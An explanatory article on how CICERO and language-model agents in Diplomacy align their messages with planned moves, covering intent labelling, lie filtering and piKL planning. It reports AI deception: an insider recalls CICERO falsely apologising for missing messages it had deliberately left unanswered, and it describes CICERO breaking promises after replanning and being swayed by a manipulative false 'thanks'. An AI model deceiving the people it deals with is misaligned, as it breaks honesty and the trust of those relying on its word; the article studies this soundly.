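# Matching messages to planned moves: CICERO and language-model agents in Diplomacy

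## What does it mean for an agent's words to match its plans?

Diplomacy is a strategy board game in which seven players negotiate in private and then write secret orders for their armies and fleets. Players don't have to keep their promises, so their moves may not match their words, and each turn leaves a record of both. This makes the game attractive to researchers who work on artificial agents, which are programs that choose their own actions in pursuit of a goal. In Diplomacy, these agents also have to talk to other players. The best-known Diplomacy agent is CICERO, which Meta presented in 2022. More recently, researchers have had general-purpose language models, the kind of program behind chatbots, play the game.

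An agent's plan is the set of orders it currently intends to submit, which may change several times while the players talk. An announcement is any statement the agent makes about what it will do, including agreement to another player's proposal. The agent's words match its plan if the announced action is in the plan when the agent announces it, even if the agent later submits different orders.

### The rules

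Each player controls one great power (Austria, England, France, Germany, Italy, Russia or Turkey) on a map of Europe before the First World War. The map has 75 regions, 34 of which are supply centres. After every autumn turn, each power adds or removes units so that it has one army or fleet for each centre it controls. A power that controls 18 centres, a majority, wins outright. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, the paper by Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues that introduced CICERO, reports that far more games end by agreement or at a preset date than with an outright win, and a scoring system then divides the points.

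Each turn begins with talk. The sixth edition of the official rulebook, Renegade Game Studios' *The Rules of Diplomacy* (2023), allows half an hour for the first turn and 15 minutes for each later one. Players may say whatever they like, and their agreements, even written ones, are not binding. In the online games that CICERO played, every conversation was private between two of the seven players. Each player then secretly writes one order for each unit, and all the orders are revealed at once, so players must decide whether to keep a promise before they can see whether their partner has kept theirs.

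A player can order a unit to hold its place, move to a neighbouring region, or support another unit, and can order a fleet at sea to convoy an army across the water. The game uses no dice, and every unit has the same strength.

Players have to deal with one another because all units are equally strong. Only one unit can occupy a region, and when one unit attacks one defender, the result is a standoff and neither moves. To push the defender out, the attacker needs a second unit to give up its own move and support the attack, making it two against one. That second unit may belong to another player. A power starts with only three or four units spread over its home territory, so it can seldom gather enough strength in the right place alone. Bakhtin and colleagues describe players as often unable to make progress without negotiating for help.

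Support also fails easily. An order to support a move has to name that exact move. If the partner orders a different one, the support has no effect, and the supporting unit has used its turn. An attack on the supporting unit can cancel the support too, provided the attack comes from a region other than the one the supported unit is moving into.

### England, Germany and Sweden

*More Victories, Less Cooperation* (Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues, 2024), a study of CICERO's play against people, illustrates the problem with a short exchange. England has a fleet in Norway, and Germany has one in the Skagerrak, the sea between Denmark, Norway and Sweden. England offers to support the German fleet's move into Sweden, and Germany agrees.

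Suppose a Russian fleet is in Sweden, so Germany cannot get in alone. If both players do what they said, the German fleet attacks with a strength of two against one, and the Russian fleet has to retreat. But suppose Germany orders its fleet to Norway instead. England's support then has no effect, because it was for a move Germany didn't make. The German fleet cannot dislodge the English fleet in Norway alone, so neither moves, and England has wasted a turn helping a partner who attacked it. If a second German unit supported the attack, say from the North Sea, England would lose Norway, and it had little reason to guard against this because it expected Germany to cooperate.

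An agent keeps its word by giving the order it promised, even if that order fails. If Germany moves towards Sweden and England orders the support, a Russian attack on Norway from St Petersburg could still cancel the support and make the German fleet bounce. England would still have kept its word, and Germany could confirm this when the players read out their orders.

To explain what went wrong when Germany attacks Norway, we need to look at four moments in the turn. Before any talk, Germany has a plan, such as moving to the North Sea. It then sends a message agreeing to go to Sweden. Talk continues with England and the five other players, and when it ends Germany again has a plan, which may be the original one, Sweden, or something that came up in the last minute. Finally, Germany submits its orders. Wongkamjan and colleagues had human players enter their intended moves before negotiation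 began, and compared these with the messages and the final orders. They did not record the plan at the end of the talk, which is needed to tell a change of mind from a mistake in writing the orders.

A message's honesty should be judged against the plan its sender holds when sending it, not the plan the sender held before the talk. If England's offer is attractive enough to draw the German fleet away from the North Sea, Germany's yes is sincere even though it contradicts its original plan. Wongkamjan and colleagues call it persuasion when a player orders a move that another player suggested and that was not among the moves the player first intended.

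### Four ways for words and moves to come apart

Germany may already plan to attack Norway when it agrees to move to Sweden. Its message is then insincere because it contradicts Germany's plan at the time of sending. This is what most people think of as betrayal in Diplomacy.

Suppose instead that Germany means to go to Sweden when it agrees, but ten minutes later Russia offers to help it take Norway, and Germany switches without telling England. This is an uncorrected change of plan, since the message was true when Germany sent it. A quick note to England would have removed most of the harm, because England could still have rewritten its own orders. The motive need not be hostile. In a milder version from Wongkamjan and colleagues, Germany sends the fleet to Denmark to defend against France and never mentions it, which leaves England's support just as useless.

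A third possibility is that Germany means to go to Sweden right up to the deadline and writes "Norway" by accident. This is failed execution, where the orders do not carry out the plan. Under the rulebook, a legal order stands even if the player wrote it by mistake, and a unit with an illegal order, or with none, holds its position. Very good players make such slips. Mead and Birsan's *Mis-Orders in Face-to-Face Tournaments* describes a player at a European Championship who ordered a fleet to Bulgaria without naming which of its two coasts, and so left a supply centre open to a single enemy unit. It also reports that veterans tend to check their orders by counting them, and miss that they have written two for one unit and none for another. Among the first-autumn mistakes it covers, English attempts to reach Norway were by far the most common.

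Lastly, Germany may promise something impossible, such as moving its fleet from the Skagerrak directly to the Baltic Sea. The two look adjacent on the map, but the rules make a fleet pass through Sweden or Denmark first. Some impossible promises are harder to spot because each part is possible by itself. Germany might tell England that the fleet will move to Sweden and tell Russia that the same fleet will hold, but it can't do both. Impossible promises matter more for artificial players than for experienced human ones. Bakhtin and colleagues list talk of impossible moves among the errors they had to suppress in CICERO's messages.

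These failures can also cancel out. Germany might agree to go to Sweden while planning to attack Norway, then change its mind and go to Sweden after all. The promise was kept even though the message was insincere when Germany sent it. A count of broken promises will therefore miss some lies and include some honest accidents.

### What a partner can see

England sees Germany's message and, once the orders are public, Germany's move, but it never sees Germany's plan. The table shows three of the cases through the turn, each ending in the same attack.

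| | Germany's message | Plan when sending it | Plan when talking ends | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insincere message | Sweden | Norway | Norway | Norway |
| Uncorrected change of plan | Sweden | Sweden | Norway | Norway |
| Failed execution | Sweden | Sweden | Sweden | Norway |

The rows differ only in the two columns England cannot see. Anyone with the map and the rules can recognise an impossible promise, but they still cannot tell whether Germany knew it was impossible.

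A partner can establish only that Germany broke a commitment, meaning that an action it announced is missing from its final orders, whatever the reason. Researchers who work from transcripts face the same limit. Wongkamjan and colleagues turn this comparison of announced actions with final orders into a formal test, and *Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025), a study of language models in the game, also checks promises against the next set of orders. Whether a broken commitment is also a deception depends on the definition of deception.

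Asking Germany afterwards does not settle much, because honest and dishonest players would both say "I typed it in wrong." Mead and Birsan estimate, from long experience rather than measurement, that when a supposed mistake hurts the player's ally or spares the player's enemy, it is deliberate about 80% of the time, and more often among veterans. They advise looking at who gained and whether the player was clever enough to have done it on purpose. They also watch faces, which players who only exchange typed messages cannot do. A player who gasps as the orders are read out has probably blundered, while one with a speech ready probably has not.

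CICERO's allies could easily guess wrong about why it had not replied. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of first-hand stories about surprising AI behaviour, includes an account by Markus Zijlstra, an expert player who worked on the system. He recalls that when CICERO had decided on a move that an ally would dislike, it often sent that ally nothing, because its checks had rejected every honest reply as bad for its position. On the next turn, it quite often began by apologising for not having seen the ally's message in time. Zijlstra presumes that it picked up the phrase from human games, where people say it after a silence. Allies frequently accepted the excuse and went on cooperating, at least until CICERO used it on the same player again.

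This is one insider's recollection, with no count of how often it happened, but it shows a limit of the four categories. CICERO had not announced a move in these cases, so it broke no commitment. Its false statement was about why it had kept silent, and comparing its messages with its orders would not reveal that.

### Agents whose plans can be read

A language model is a neural network that learns from an enormous amount of writing to predict how a text continues. Its developers then train it to follow instructions and solve problems. It can write a convincing promise because it has learned from many examples, but learning to predict text does not by itself make the model's later orders match that promise. In the published version of *Democratizing Diplomacy*, Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2026) had many such models play the full game without special training and found that the larger models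 did best, while the smaller ones still played adequately.

CICERO is an older and more specialised design. Meta's researchers combined a program that plans moves with a separate language model, which they had trained further on messages from about 40,000 human games. The planner gives the language model an intent, which is a set of planned actions for CICERO and for the player it is writing to, and the language model writes a message that fits this intent.

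In its main test, CICERO played 40 games in an anonymous online league between 19 August and 13 October 2022, against 82 people who did not know one of the players was a machine. Negotiation lasted five minutes a turn, and games stopped at the end of game year 1908. Each player's share of the points was proportional to the square of the number of centres they held, so ten centres earned four times as many points as five. An equal split among the seven players would give each about 14.3%. CICERO averaged 25.8% and its opponents 12.4%, and it ranked in the top 10% of those who had played more than one game.

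A high score does not show that CICERO's words matched its moves, because a skilful liar could have scored as well. The separate planner is more useful for checking this, because it leaves a record of the intended moves that other players could not see. Wongkamjan and colleagues could read CICERO's intended moves from its logs, but they had to ask their human players what they intended and trust the answers.

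## How did CICERO learn to write messages that follow a plan?

A language model trained only to imitate Diplomacy players has no information about the moves its own agent will make. If it is writing Germany's messages and England offers to support the German fleet into Sweden, it will probably accept, because people usually accept help. If a separate planner has chosen to send the fleet to Norway, the message is false, and nothing in the system has checked it against the planned move.

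Meta's researchers used intents, or planned moves, to keep CICERO's messages consistent with its plans. To learn to follow intents, CICERO's language model needed millions of human messages paired with the plans behind them. Players don't record their plans when they send a message, so the researchers had to reconstruct them.

### Earlier systems that planned and then wrote

In *Deal or No Deal?*, Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017) trained a single network on 5,808 conversations in which two people divided up books, hats and balls that each of them valued differently. The version that only imitated these people wrote fluently but gave too much away. Against humans it averaged 4.7 points out of ten, to their 5.8. The researchers then trained it for higher scores in practice negotiations, and had it simulate how the conversation might continue after each of ten candidate messages. This made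 it a tougher negotiator, but the same parameters controlled both strategy and wording, so training for higher scores could make its language worse. The improved versions also tended to open with "Deal" or "I agree" and then make a counter-offer, which annoyed their human partners.

Yarats and Lewis (2017), in *Hierarchical Text Generation and Planning for Strategic Dialogue*, built a network that first picks one of 50 codes and then writes a message to fit it. The network learned to group messages by the replies and deals that followed, so two messages with very different wording could share a code. Human conversations contain a deal only at the end, so a second model estimated, after every message, which deal the pair would make if they stopped talking there. CICERO's designers, who included Mike Lewis, later used much the same idea. The two-step network averaged 6.75 points against the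 older word-by-word design, compared with 5.33 when the older design played against itself. The codes are only numbers, though, so a person has to guess from examples what each one means.

*Decoupling Strategy and Generation in Negotiation Dialogues* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2018) describes a system that haggles over second-hand goods using plans people can read. One component chooses a move such as propose(price=50), and another finds a suitable human-written sentence in a database and fills in the price. A programmer can also override the chosen move with a rule, such as splitting the difference. The system has fewer than ten types of move, and simple keyword rules are enough to recognise them in human messages. Such rules would not be enough in Diplomacy, where one message may concern several units belonging to two players.

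CICERO's language model learned the connection between plan and message in training. Newer agents often use prompts, or written instructions, to make a general language model keep planning and wording separate. In *PieArena* (2026), a test of negotiating agents, one type of agent privately notes what each side wants and sets goals for the round before it writes a message. The agent in *TradeWar* (2026), a trade-negotiation benchmark, can make several counter-offers from one plan, and a program checks each formal proposal against that plan before the agent signs. In *Democratizing Diplomacy*, the model is prompted after the talk to state its intentions privately, including whether it means to carry out the moves it agreed to.

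### What counts as an intent

Bakhtin and colleagues define a message's intent as the most likely set of actions that its sender and recipient will take if no further dialogue follows. The actions cover the current turn and several later ones. An intent is a list of orders in the game's notation, without motives or feelings.

The list includes the recipient's orders, so it can represent a request as well as an announcement. Meta's public introduction to the system, *CICERO* (2022), gives the example of a plan in which England supports a French move into Burgundy. When CICERO plays France, this plan might lead it to ask England for that support.

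The researchers considered richer intents that would also specify a message's tone, other players' moves or particular orders to discuss. They decided against these because they would be harder to label in human messages, would be harder for the planner to choose, and might give the language model combinations unlike any in its training data. As a result, an intent specifies the orders a message should be consistent with, and the language model chooses which of them to mention and whether to ask, offer or explain.

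### Labelling the human messages

The training data came from webDiplomacy.net, a site where people play Diplomacy, and included 40,408 games with dialogue and about 12.9 million messages. The orders that a message's sender and recipient submitted at the end of the turn are often the wrong label for it, even though they are the obvious choice.

One reason is that players lie. If Germany promises England that it will move to Sweden, then orders its fleet to Norway as it had planned, the label would be Norway. A model trained on many such pairs would learn to promise a move to Sweden when it plans to attack Norway, and more generally to lie about hostile plans as human players do.

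An honest player's final orders can also be the wrong label for an earlier message, because players change their plans as they talk. In an example from Bakhtin and colleagues, England asks France, "Do you want NTH to support BEL?", offering the support of its North Sea fleet to a French unit in Belgium. France replies that the unit is moving to Holland, and England agrees to support that move. The final orders match the end of the conversation, but not England's opening offer to help the unit stay in Belgium.

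The researchers therefore trained a second network, the intent model, to infer orders from the conversation. Brown, Dinan and colleagues (2022), in *Supplementary Materials for Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, describe how they took a smaller language model already trained on Diplomacy messages and taught it to predict the orders a player submitted at the end of a turn. Its inputs were the board, past orders and the messages. Training on every turn would have taught the model to allow for lies, but a useful label has to match the orders that the message implies. The researchers removed the turns that looked most dishonest from the training data for this reason.

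Nobody had marked the lies in these games, so the researchers looked for turns that were likely to provoke an accusation. They drew up a list of messages such as "you lied to me last turn" and used an early dialogue model, trained without intents, to estimate how likely a player was to send one of them at the start of the next turn. The resulting lie score is

$$L(s_t, D_t) = \max_{i,j} \sum_{m \in M} P_{i \to j}(m \mid s_{t+1}, D_t)$$

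Here $D_t$ is the dialogue of turn $t$, $s_t$ is the state of the game on that turn, and $s_{t+1}$ is the state on the next turn, when everyone has seen the orders. $M$ is the list of accusations, and $P_{i \to j}(m \mid s_{t+1}, D_t)$ is the estimated probability that player $i$ sends accusation $m$ to player $j$. The sum adds up the probabilities of all the accusations, and the maximum picks the pair of players with the highest total, so one serious betrayal is enough to give a turn a high score.

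The researchers dropped the 5% of turns with the highest scores. They chose this cut-off, and it is not an estimate of how often people lie. The score cannot distinguish an insincere message from an uncorrected change of plan or a mistyped order. This hardly matters for labelling, because in all three cases the orders are a poor guide to what the messages said. A lie that the victim was unlikely to complain about could still remain in the data.

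The researchers then used the trained intent model to label each message in three steps. They first cut off the conversation just after the message, so that nothing said later could affect the label. They then added two invented messages, one from each player, both reading "I've entered those orders." Finally, the intent model predicted the sender's and recipient's orders as if the conversation had ended there in agreement. Its input included all of the sender's conversations when it predicted the sender's orders, but only the conversation between the two players when it predicted the recipient's. In the Belgian example, the label for England's opening offer now has the North Sea fleet supporting Belgium and the French unit holding. The label for England's later agreement has the move to Holland.

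The invented agreement is useful because many messages are requests. A player who reads "Can you move Munich to Burgundy?" may well refuse, and without the agreement the intent model would have to account for that chance. The labels therefore differ slightly from the definition of an intent, because they give the orders that would follow if both players were honest and had agreed, even when refusal or betrayal was the most likely outcome.

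CICERO's dialogue model could therefore learn from liars without learning to lie as they did. The researchers removed the suspicious turns only from the intent model's training data, so the dialogue model still saw false promises. But Germany's false promise about Sweden was now labeled with a move to Sweden, so the dialogue model could learn to associate such a message with a plan to go there. In Vice's *Meta's Board Gaming AI Learned Not To Lie*, Andrew Goff, an expert player who worked on CICERO, says that the language model had to "overcome the density of human lying in the training data" to play well.

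To check the labels, the researchers listed by hand the orders mentioned in each of 194 messages, then counted how often the intent model's prediction included those orders. A basic version of the model included them 77% of the time. Starting from a model already trained on Diplomacy messages raised this to 87%, adding the invented agreements raised it to 93%, and removing the suspicious turns raised it to 97%. The last step therefore fixed only about eight of the 194 labels, fewer than either earlier step. The test did not check the orders in the labels that the messages left unmentioned.

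### Training on messages and intents

The dialogue model began as R2C2, a language model with 2.7 billion parameters trained on internet text. Meta's researchers trained it further to reproduce each human message from the situation in which the player wrote it. The input included the earlier conversation, the board, past orders, the time since the last message, the label from the intent model, and the sender's skill on a scale from one to five. During games the researchers always set the skill rating to five so that the model would imitate strong players.

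Brown and colleagues give a made-up training example in which Turkey asks Austria for support into the Ionian Sea. In the label, a Turkish fleet moves from the Aegean to the Ionian and an Austrian fleet in Greece supports it. The label also contains orders for seven other units, which the message doesn't mention, and a plan for the following spring. The model has to learn from many such examples which part of a plan is worth mentioning.

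For a single message, training tries to make the following quantity small:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{k=1}^{|y|} \log p_\theta(y_k \mid x, y_{<k}, z)$$

The message $y$ has $|y|$ tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The token at position $k$ is $y_k$, and the tokens before it are $y_{<k}$. The intent is $z$, and $x$ is everything else in the input, such as the board and the conversation. The model's adjustable parameters are $\theta$, and $p_\theta$ is the probability that the model gives to the correct next token. A probability close to one adds almost nothing to the sum because its logarithm is close to zero, while a low probability adds a large penalty. Ordinary imitation uses the same formula without $z$.

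Suppose a message begins "I'll move to" and continues with "Sweden". Without the intent $z$, the model might give "Sweden" a probability of 0.5, for a penalty of about 0.69. If $z$ contains the move to Sweden and the model has learned to use it, the probability might rise to 0.95 and the penalty fall to about 0.05. Training therefore pushes the model to rely on the intent, but only if the labels usually fit the messages. Otherwise, $z$ would do little to help predict the next word, and the model would learn to ignore it. When CICERO plays, its planner supplies $z$ in place of the intent model.

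Players rarely tell a victim about an attack in advance, so the training data contained few messages that matched a hostile plan. Bakhtin and colleagues report that when CICERO intended to attack, its dialogue model sometimes received an input unlike those it had trained on. An honest message could also warn the victim. CICERO relied on filters to limit both problems.

The first message of a game was also difficult, because the model had no earlier conversation whose style it could continue. The researchers inserted two sample messages by expert players into the history. In a blind comparison of 121 pairs, the judges preferred the opening messages written with these samples 73% of the time.

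### One position, three plans

Bakhtin and colleagues showed the effect of intents using an early position in which CICERO, playing England, has an army in Edinburgh. They gave the dialogue model three different plans and had it write to France, Germany and Russia under each.

| England's plan | Message to France | Message to Germany | Message to Russia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convoy the army to Belgium with French and German support, and take Norway in a way that is friendly to Russia | Asks for support into Belgium | Asks for support into Belgium and predicts that France will fall | Mentions a chance at Belgium and asks for help into Denmark next year |
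| Convoy the army to Norway and move to the Barents Sea against Russia | Asks what the plan is for Belgium | Announces both moves | Asks whether Russia minds an English army in Norway |
| Convoy the army to Norway and support France into Belgium to keep Germany out | Offers support into Belgium | Predicts three new units for Germany unless France blocks it, and asks about blocking Russia | Asks the same question about Norway |

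The messages change with the plan as expected. England asks France for support into Belgium when it wants Belgium for itself, and offers to support France there when it wants France to have it. In these messages, England never announces a move it isn't planning.

The messages are not especially candid, however. Russia gets the same question about Norway under the second and third plans, although the second also sends a fleet against it. The question fits both plans because it doesn't mention the Barents Sea. Under the first plan, England asks France for help while telling Germany that France is about to collapse. An intent lists orders, so it doesn't stop England from flattering one player and dismissing another, as long as what England says about its moves is accurate.

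### Did the intents help?

Meta's researchers compared three versions of the dialogue model in 126 situations from human games. One version received only the conversation, another also received the state of the game, and the full CICERO version received both of these and the intent. Two expert players judged whether each message fitted the state of the game, whether it fitted the agent's plan, and whether it was notably better than an average person's message.

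The table gives the percentage of messages that passed each test before any filtering. It also gives each model's perplexity, a measure of how well it predicted human messages it had not trained on (lower is better). A perplexity of eight means that, on average, the model's prediction of the next token was as uncertain as a choice among eight equally likely tokens.

| Model | Fits the board | Fits the plan | High quality | Perplexity |
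|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 61.90 | 76.19 | 20.64 | 8.02 |
| With game state | 84.13 | 83.33 | 29.37 | 7.94 |
| With game state and intents (CICERO) | 87.30 | 92.86 | 37.30 | 7.70 |

Giving the model the board accounts for most of the improvement in how often its messages fit the board. Adding the intents most clearly improved how often messages fit the plan, cutting failures from 21 to nine out of 126. Even the model given only the conversation wrote messages that fit the plan about three times in four, probably because many messages are too vague to contradict any plan and the earlier conversation often reveals the plan.

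The sample is small. If we treat each model's ratings as independent, the gain of 9.5 percentage points in fitting the plan has a margin of error of about eight points either way. The gains from intents in fitting the board and in overall quality are smaller than their margins of error. All three models wrote messages for the same situations, so a paired analysis might narrow these margins.

Brown and colleagues disclose that both raters co-wrote the CICERO paper. The raters knew that a machine had written every message but not which of the three models it was, so they had limited ability to favour their own system. They had also picked the situations for being interesting, so the percentages may not hold for ordinary turns.

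Better-rated messages did not lead to higher scores in simulated games. Brown and colleagues had CICERO play 280 games against six copies of an agent that imitated human moves and messages, and it averaged 32.0% of the points. A version without intents averaged 35.5%. This comparison does not isolate the effect of intents, because removing them also meant switching off all the message filters, and the agent then sent more messages. The imitating opponents had learned that players who exchange many friendly messages tend to cooperate, so they rewarded an agent for sending many messages, almost regardless of what it said. Against six copies of CICERO, the version without intents averaged 14.5%, about an equal share among the seven players.

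Meta's researchers never tested a version of CICERO without intents in games with humans, who might have reacted differently to messages that didn't fit the sender's moves. Answering questions on Reddit in December 2022 as MetaAI_Official, the team called the intents critical to the research. They said they hadn't run this test because players would probably have found such a version too frustrating to cooperate with and would quickly have recognised it as a machine.

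## How did CICERO choose its plan, and when did it change its mind?

CICERO's planner used the same procedure to choose an intent for every message and a set of orders at the deadline. It predicted what the other six players would do, based on the board and their conversations with CICERO, and then looked for the orders that would score best against those predictions. A new message could therefore change the plan after CICERO had already told someone about the old one.

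### Predicting the other players

Meta's researchers first trained a network by imitation to predict the orders of all seven players from what one of them can see. The network takes the same kinds of input as the intent model and gives a probability to each set of orders a player might submit. A list of probabilities like this is called a policy, and this one is the anchor policy.

Programs that only imitate people tend to play worse than the people they copy. Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, showed that planning can correct this and also make the imitation more accurate. In chess, a network trained on players rated 1900 to 1999 predicted 53.2% of such players' moves. Adjusting its choices with a search for good moves raised this to 54.3% and improved its play. The researchers also devised piKL, an algorithm for games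 in which everyone moves at once.

piKL assumes that each player wants a high score but also tends to play as people usually do. Player $i$ therefore tries to maximise

$$U_i(\pi_i, \pi_{-i}) = u_i(\pi_i, \pi_{-i}) - \lambda\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_i \,\|\, \tau_i)$$

Here $\pi_i$ is the player's policy, $\pi_{-i}$ is everyone else's, $u_i$ is the player's expected score, and $\tau_i$ is the anchor policy. The Kullback-Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the player's policy is from the anchor. It is zero when the two are identical and grows as the player puts more probability on orders that people rarely give. $\lambda$ sets how much this distance matters.

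The algorithm works in rounds. In each round, it gives a set of orders $a$ a probability proportional to

$$\tau_i(a)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{Q_i(a)}{\lambda}\right)$$

where $Q_i(a)$ is the average score those orders would have earned against the other players' policies so far. It then averages the result with the earlier rounds and repeats.

Suppose Germany has told England that it will move to Sweden. The anchor gives that move a 90% probability and an attack on Norway 10%, but the attack would raise Germany's expected score by 0.02. If we keep these values fixed, a $\lambda$ of 0.3 leaves the chance of an attack at about 11%. The chance rises to 45% at a $\lambda$ of 0.01, and at 0.001 the attack is almost certain.

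The best $\lambda$ for a given opponent was unknown, so CICERO used six values between 0.001 and 0.3 and gave them equal weight. In the example, this mixture gives about a 47% chance of an attack. The method comes from *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022), which treats each value as a type of player, from those who closely imitate human habits to those who mostly pursue points. In a 200-game tournament of Diplomacy without messages, the paper's two agents, which used this method, had the highest average scores of all participants who played more than two games.

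### How a message changes the predictions

Messages affect the predictions through the anchor policy. If England writes that it will leave the Channel, the anchor policy gives a higher probability to orders in which it leaves, because players who say they will make a move often make it.

This makes the anchor easy to manipulate. In an example from Brown and colleagues, the imitation network assigns a probability of about 94% to England convoying an army to Norway. Russia, which would much prefer the army to go to Belgium, then writes, "Thanks for agreeing to convoy your army to Bel this turn!" England had not agreed to this, but the network now gives Belgium a probability of 85%. In human games, such thanks usually follow a real agreement, so the network has learned to treat them as a sign of one.

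Planning guards against this by also considering what the orders are worth. If going to Belgium is bad for England, piKL lowers the probability of that move again, and Brown and colleagues report that this removed the weakness. But judging by the formula, the protection seems to depend on how much the orders differ in value. If two sets of orders are worth the same to a player, their values cancel out and only the anchor separates them, so a false "thanks for agreeing" could still shift the prediction when that player would lose little by changing orders.

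CICERO handled possible lies by other players in the same way, combining what people usually do after such a message with whether the sender would gain by doing something else. According to Bakhtin and colleagues, it never explicitly judged whether a message was deceptive.

The planner also had to account for private conversations. France, for instance, cannot react to a move to Venice that only Italy and Austria have discussed. CICERO therefore ran piKL separately with each opponent for 256 rounds, using only its conversation with that opponent, and predicted the other five players' orders with a network that took no messages as input. It then drew 1,000 combinations of the six opponents' predicted orders and gave more weight to those that fit together, since Germany and France, for example, may have agreed in private which French move Germany will support.

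### Choosing its own orders

With these predictions in place, CICERO chose the set of orders $a_i$ that maximised

$$u_i(a_i, \pi_{-i}) + \lambda \log \tau_i(a_i), \qquad \lambda = 0.003$$

The first term is the orders' expected score against the other players' predicted moves. The second term ties CICERO's moves to what it has said by penalizing orders to which the anchor assigns a low probability, based on the board and CICERO's own conversations.

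To see how strong the tie is, we need the scale of the scores. A network estimates each player's expected share of the game's points, which averages about 0.143. Suppose that, after a promise, the anchor makes breaking it 100 times less likely than keeping it. The penalty for breaking it is then

$$0.003 \times \ln 100 \approx 0.014$$

CICERO would break the promise if doing so raised its expected score by more than 0.014, about a tenth of an average player's share. The penalty grows slowly because it depends on a logarithm. For orders 1,000 times less likely, the penalty is only 0.021.

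In a made-up final position, the surviving powers hold 10, 8, 6, 5, 3 and 2 supply centres. Under the league's scoring, the player with six gets about 15.1% of the points. If that player had taken one more centre from the player with eight, the share would have been 20.8%. The extra centre adds about 0.056 to the player's share, so a one-in-four chance of gaining it would outweigh the penalty.

When predicting other players' moves, CICERO allowed for a much stronger tie to the anchor. At the largest $\lambda$ in the mixture, 0.3, the same departure would carry a penalty of 1.38, more than all the points in the game. Bakhtin and colleagues say they wanted dialogue to shape CICERO's expectations of others more than its own choice, so that it could depart from typical human play when that play was poor. The agents of Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues also used a low $\lambda$ for their own moves. While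 computing its predictions, CICERO drew its own $\lambda$ from the full mixture too, because opponents could not know how loosely it was tied to the anchor.

Brown and colleagues say that the penalty, though small, made CICERO prefer consistency with the dialogue when several sets of orders had similar values. MetaAI_Official says in its Reddit answers that, in the extreme case where CICERO was certain to lose whatever it did, CICERO simply played in a human-like way, which might mean retaliating against players who had attacked it.

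The penalty is also only a rough measure of broken promises. The anchor gives a low probability to any unusual play, so a clever opening that breaks no promise can be penalized as heavily as a betrayal. If people in a certain position often promise peace and then attack, the anchor won't give the attack a low probability, and the penalty for breaking the promise will be small. The probability is for the whole set of orders, so one surprising order for a distant unit can lower it as much as a broken agreement.

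Earlier messages also limited which orders CICERO considered. A player with many units has too many possible sets of orders to compare, so CICERO made a shortlist. It took 30 sets from the anchor policy and 30 from a network that did not use the dialogue, then kept the 35 that were most likely under the anchor policy. A set of orders that strongly contradicted the conversation could be left off the shortlist, even if it might have gained many points.

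### Turning the plan into an intent

The chosen orders became CICERO's half of the intent. The planner passed on a single set of orders, although it could have passed on several with probabilities attached. Brown and colleagues say this was to avoid inconsistency between what CICERO said and what it did. If the planner had passed on both Sweden and Norway as options, the language model could have announced one while CICERO ordered the other. Bakhtin and colleagues add that using a single set made CICERO as honest and as easy to coordinate with as possible.

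For the recipient's half, CICERO looked for orders that would help it and that the recipient might plausibly accept. A set of orders needed at least a tenth of the probability of the most likely set, both in piKL's prediction of what the recipient would do and in a network's prediction of which orders a human would bring up in the next message. Among the sets that qualified, CICERO picked the one with the highest expected score for itself, assuming that it carried out its own plan.

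Suppose CICERO is playing England and plans to support Germany's fleet into Sweden. The table gives invented probabilities for Germany's four options.

| Germany's fleet | Predicted by piKL | Likely topic of a human message | Passes both tests? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moves to Denmark | 50% | 34% | Yes |
| Holds | 26% | 4% | No |
| Moves to Sweden | 20% | 60% | Yes |
| Moves to Norway | 4% | 2% | No |

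The cut-offs are 5% in the first column and 6% in the second, and Denmark and Sweden pass both. England's support is useful only if Germany goes to Sweden, so CICERO would probably propose Sweden, even though it gives Denmark a higher probability. The piKL prediction includes players who mainly pursue points, so a move that would benefit Germany can pass the test even if Germany hasn't thought of it. If no option passed both tests, CICERO used the one that a human message would most likely mention.

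The intent also had to cover the next turn or so, because players often discuss what they will do later. To save time, CICERO did not plan these later orders but used the network that imitates human intents to predict them from the current turn's orders. The researchers considered careful planning less important here because the future position was so uncertain. A promise of help next spring was therefore based on a guess about how a human might continue. When spring came, CICERO planned again from the new position, and the earlier promise could affect that plan only through the anchor policy, with the same weak penalty for breaking it.

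### Replanning after every message

CICERO recomputed its intents each time it sent or received a message, and at the end of the turn it submitted the most recent plan. Bakhtin and colleagues illustrate this with a position in which CICERO, playing France, is fighting England and has just offered to end the fight so that England can concentrate on Russia and France on Italy. They gave CICERO three different replies to the offer.

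| England's reply | What CICERO predicted or rejected | What CICERO planned |
|---|---|---|
| Agrees to leave the Channel if the French fleet withdraws to the North Atlantic | An English withdrawal to the North Sea, with a probability of 85% | Withdraw the fleet and start moving armies away from the coast |
| Refuses, because France has been fighting it all game | An English attack, with a probability of about 90% | Attack Edinburgh with the fleet and keep the armies on the coast |
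| Agrees, but only if France also moves its armies out of Kiel and Holland | Rejected leaving Kiel and Holland as too dangerous | Withdraw the fleet but keep the armies on the coast |

The first two replies lead CICERO to nearly opposite plans from the same board. In the second case, CICERO offers peace and then plans an attack, but this breaks no agreement because England has turned the offer down. In the third, CICERO accepts the part of the deal that suits it and rejects the demand that would leave it exposed, which shows that its trust has limits.

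CICERO can also attack after accepting an agreement. Suppose CICERO, playing Germany, has sincerely promised England to go to Sweden, and Russia then offers to support Germany's fleet into Norway. The anchor now makes Russian support more likely, which raises the expected score of attacking Norway. If the gain exceeds the penalty for departing from the earlier talk, the plan changes. The penalty will probably be smaller if CICERO has also accepted Russia's offer, because the anchor then reflects an agreement to attack as well as a promise not to. Unless a later message reverses the change, CICERO attacks Norway, and its message to England becomes false.

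MetaAI_Official attributes CICERO's broken promises to changes of plan. One team member wrote that CICERO might change its mind about its moves but did not intentionally lie to mislead opponents. Andrew Goff, the expert player on the team, said that it meant its messages when it sent them and changed its plan later. CICERO's design supports this as an account of what usually happened, but Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledge that some messages contradicted the plan when they were sent.

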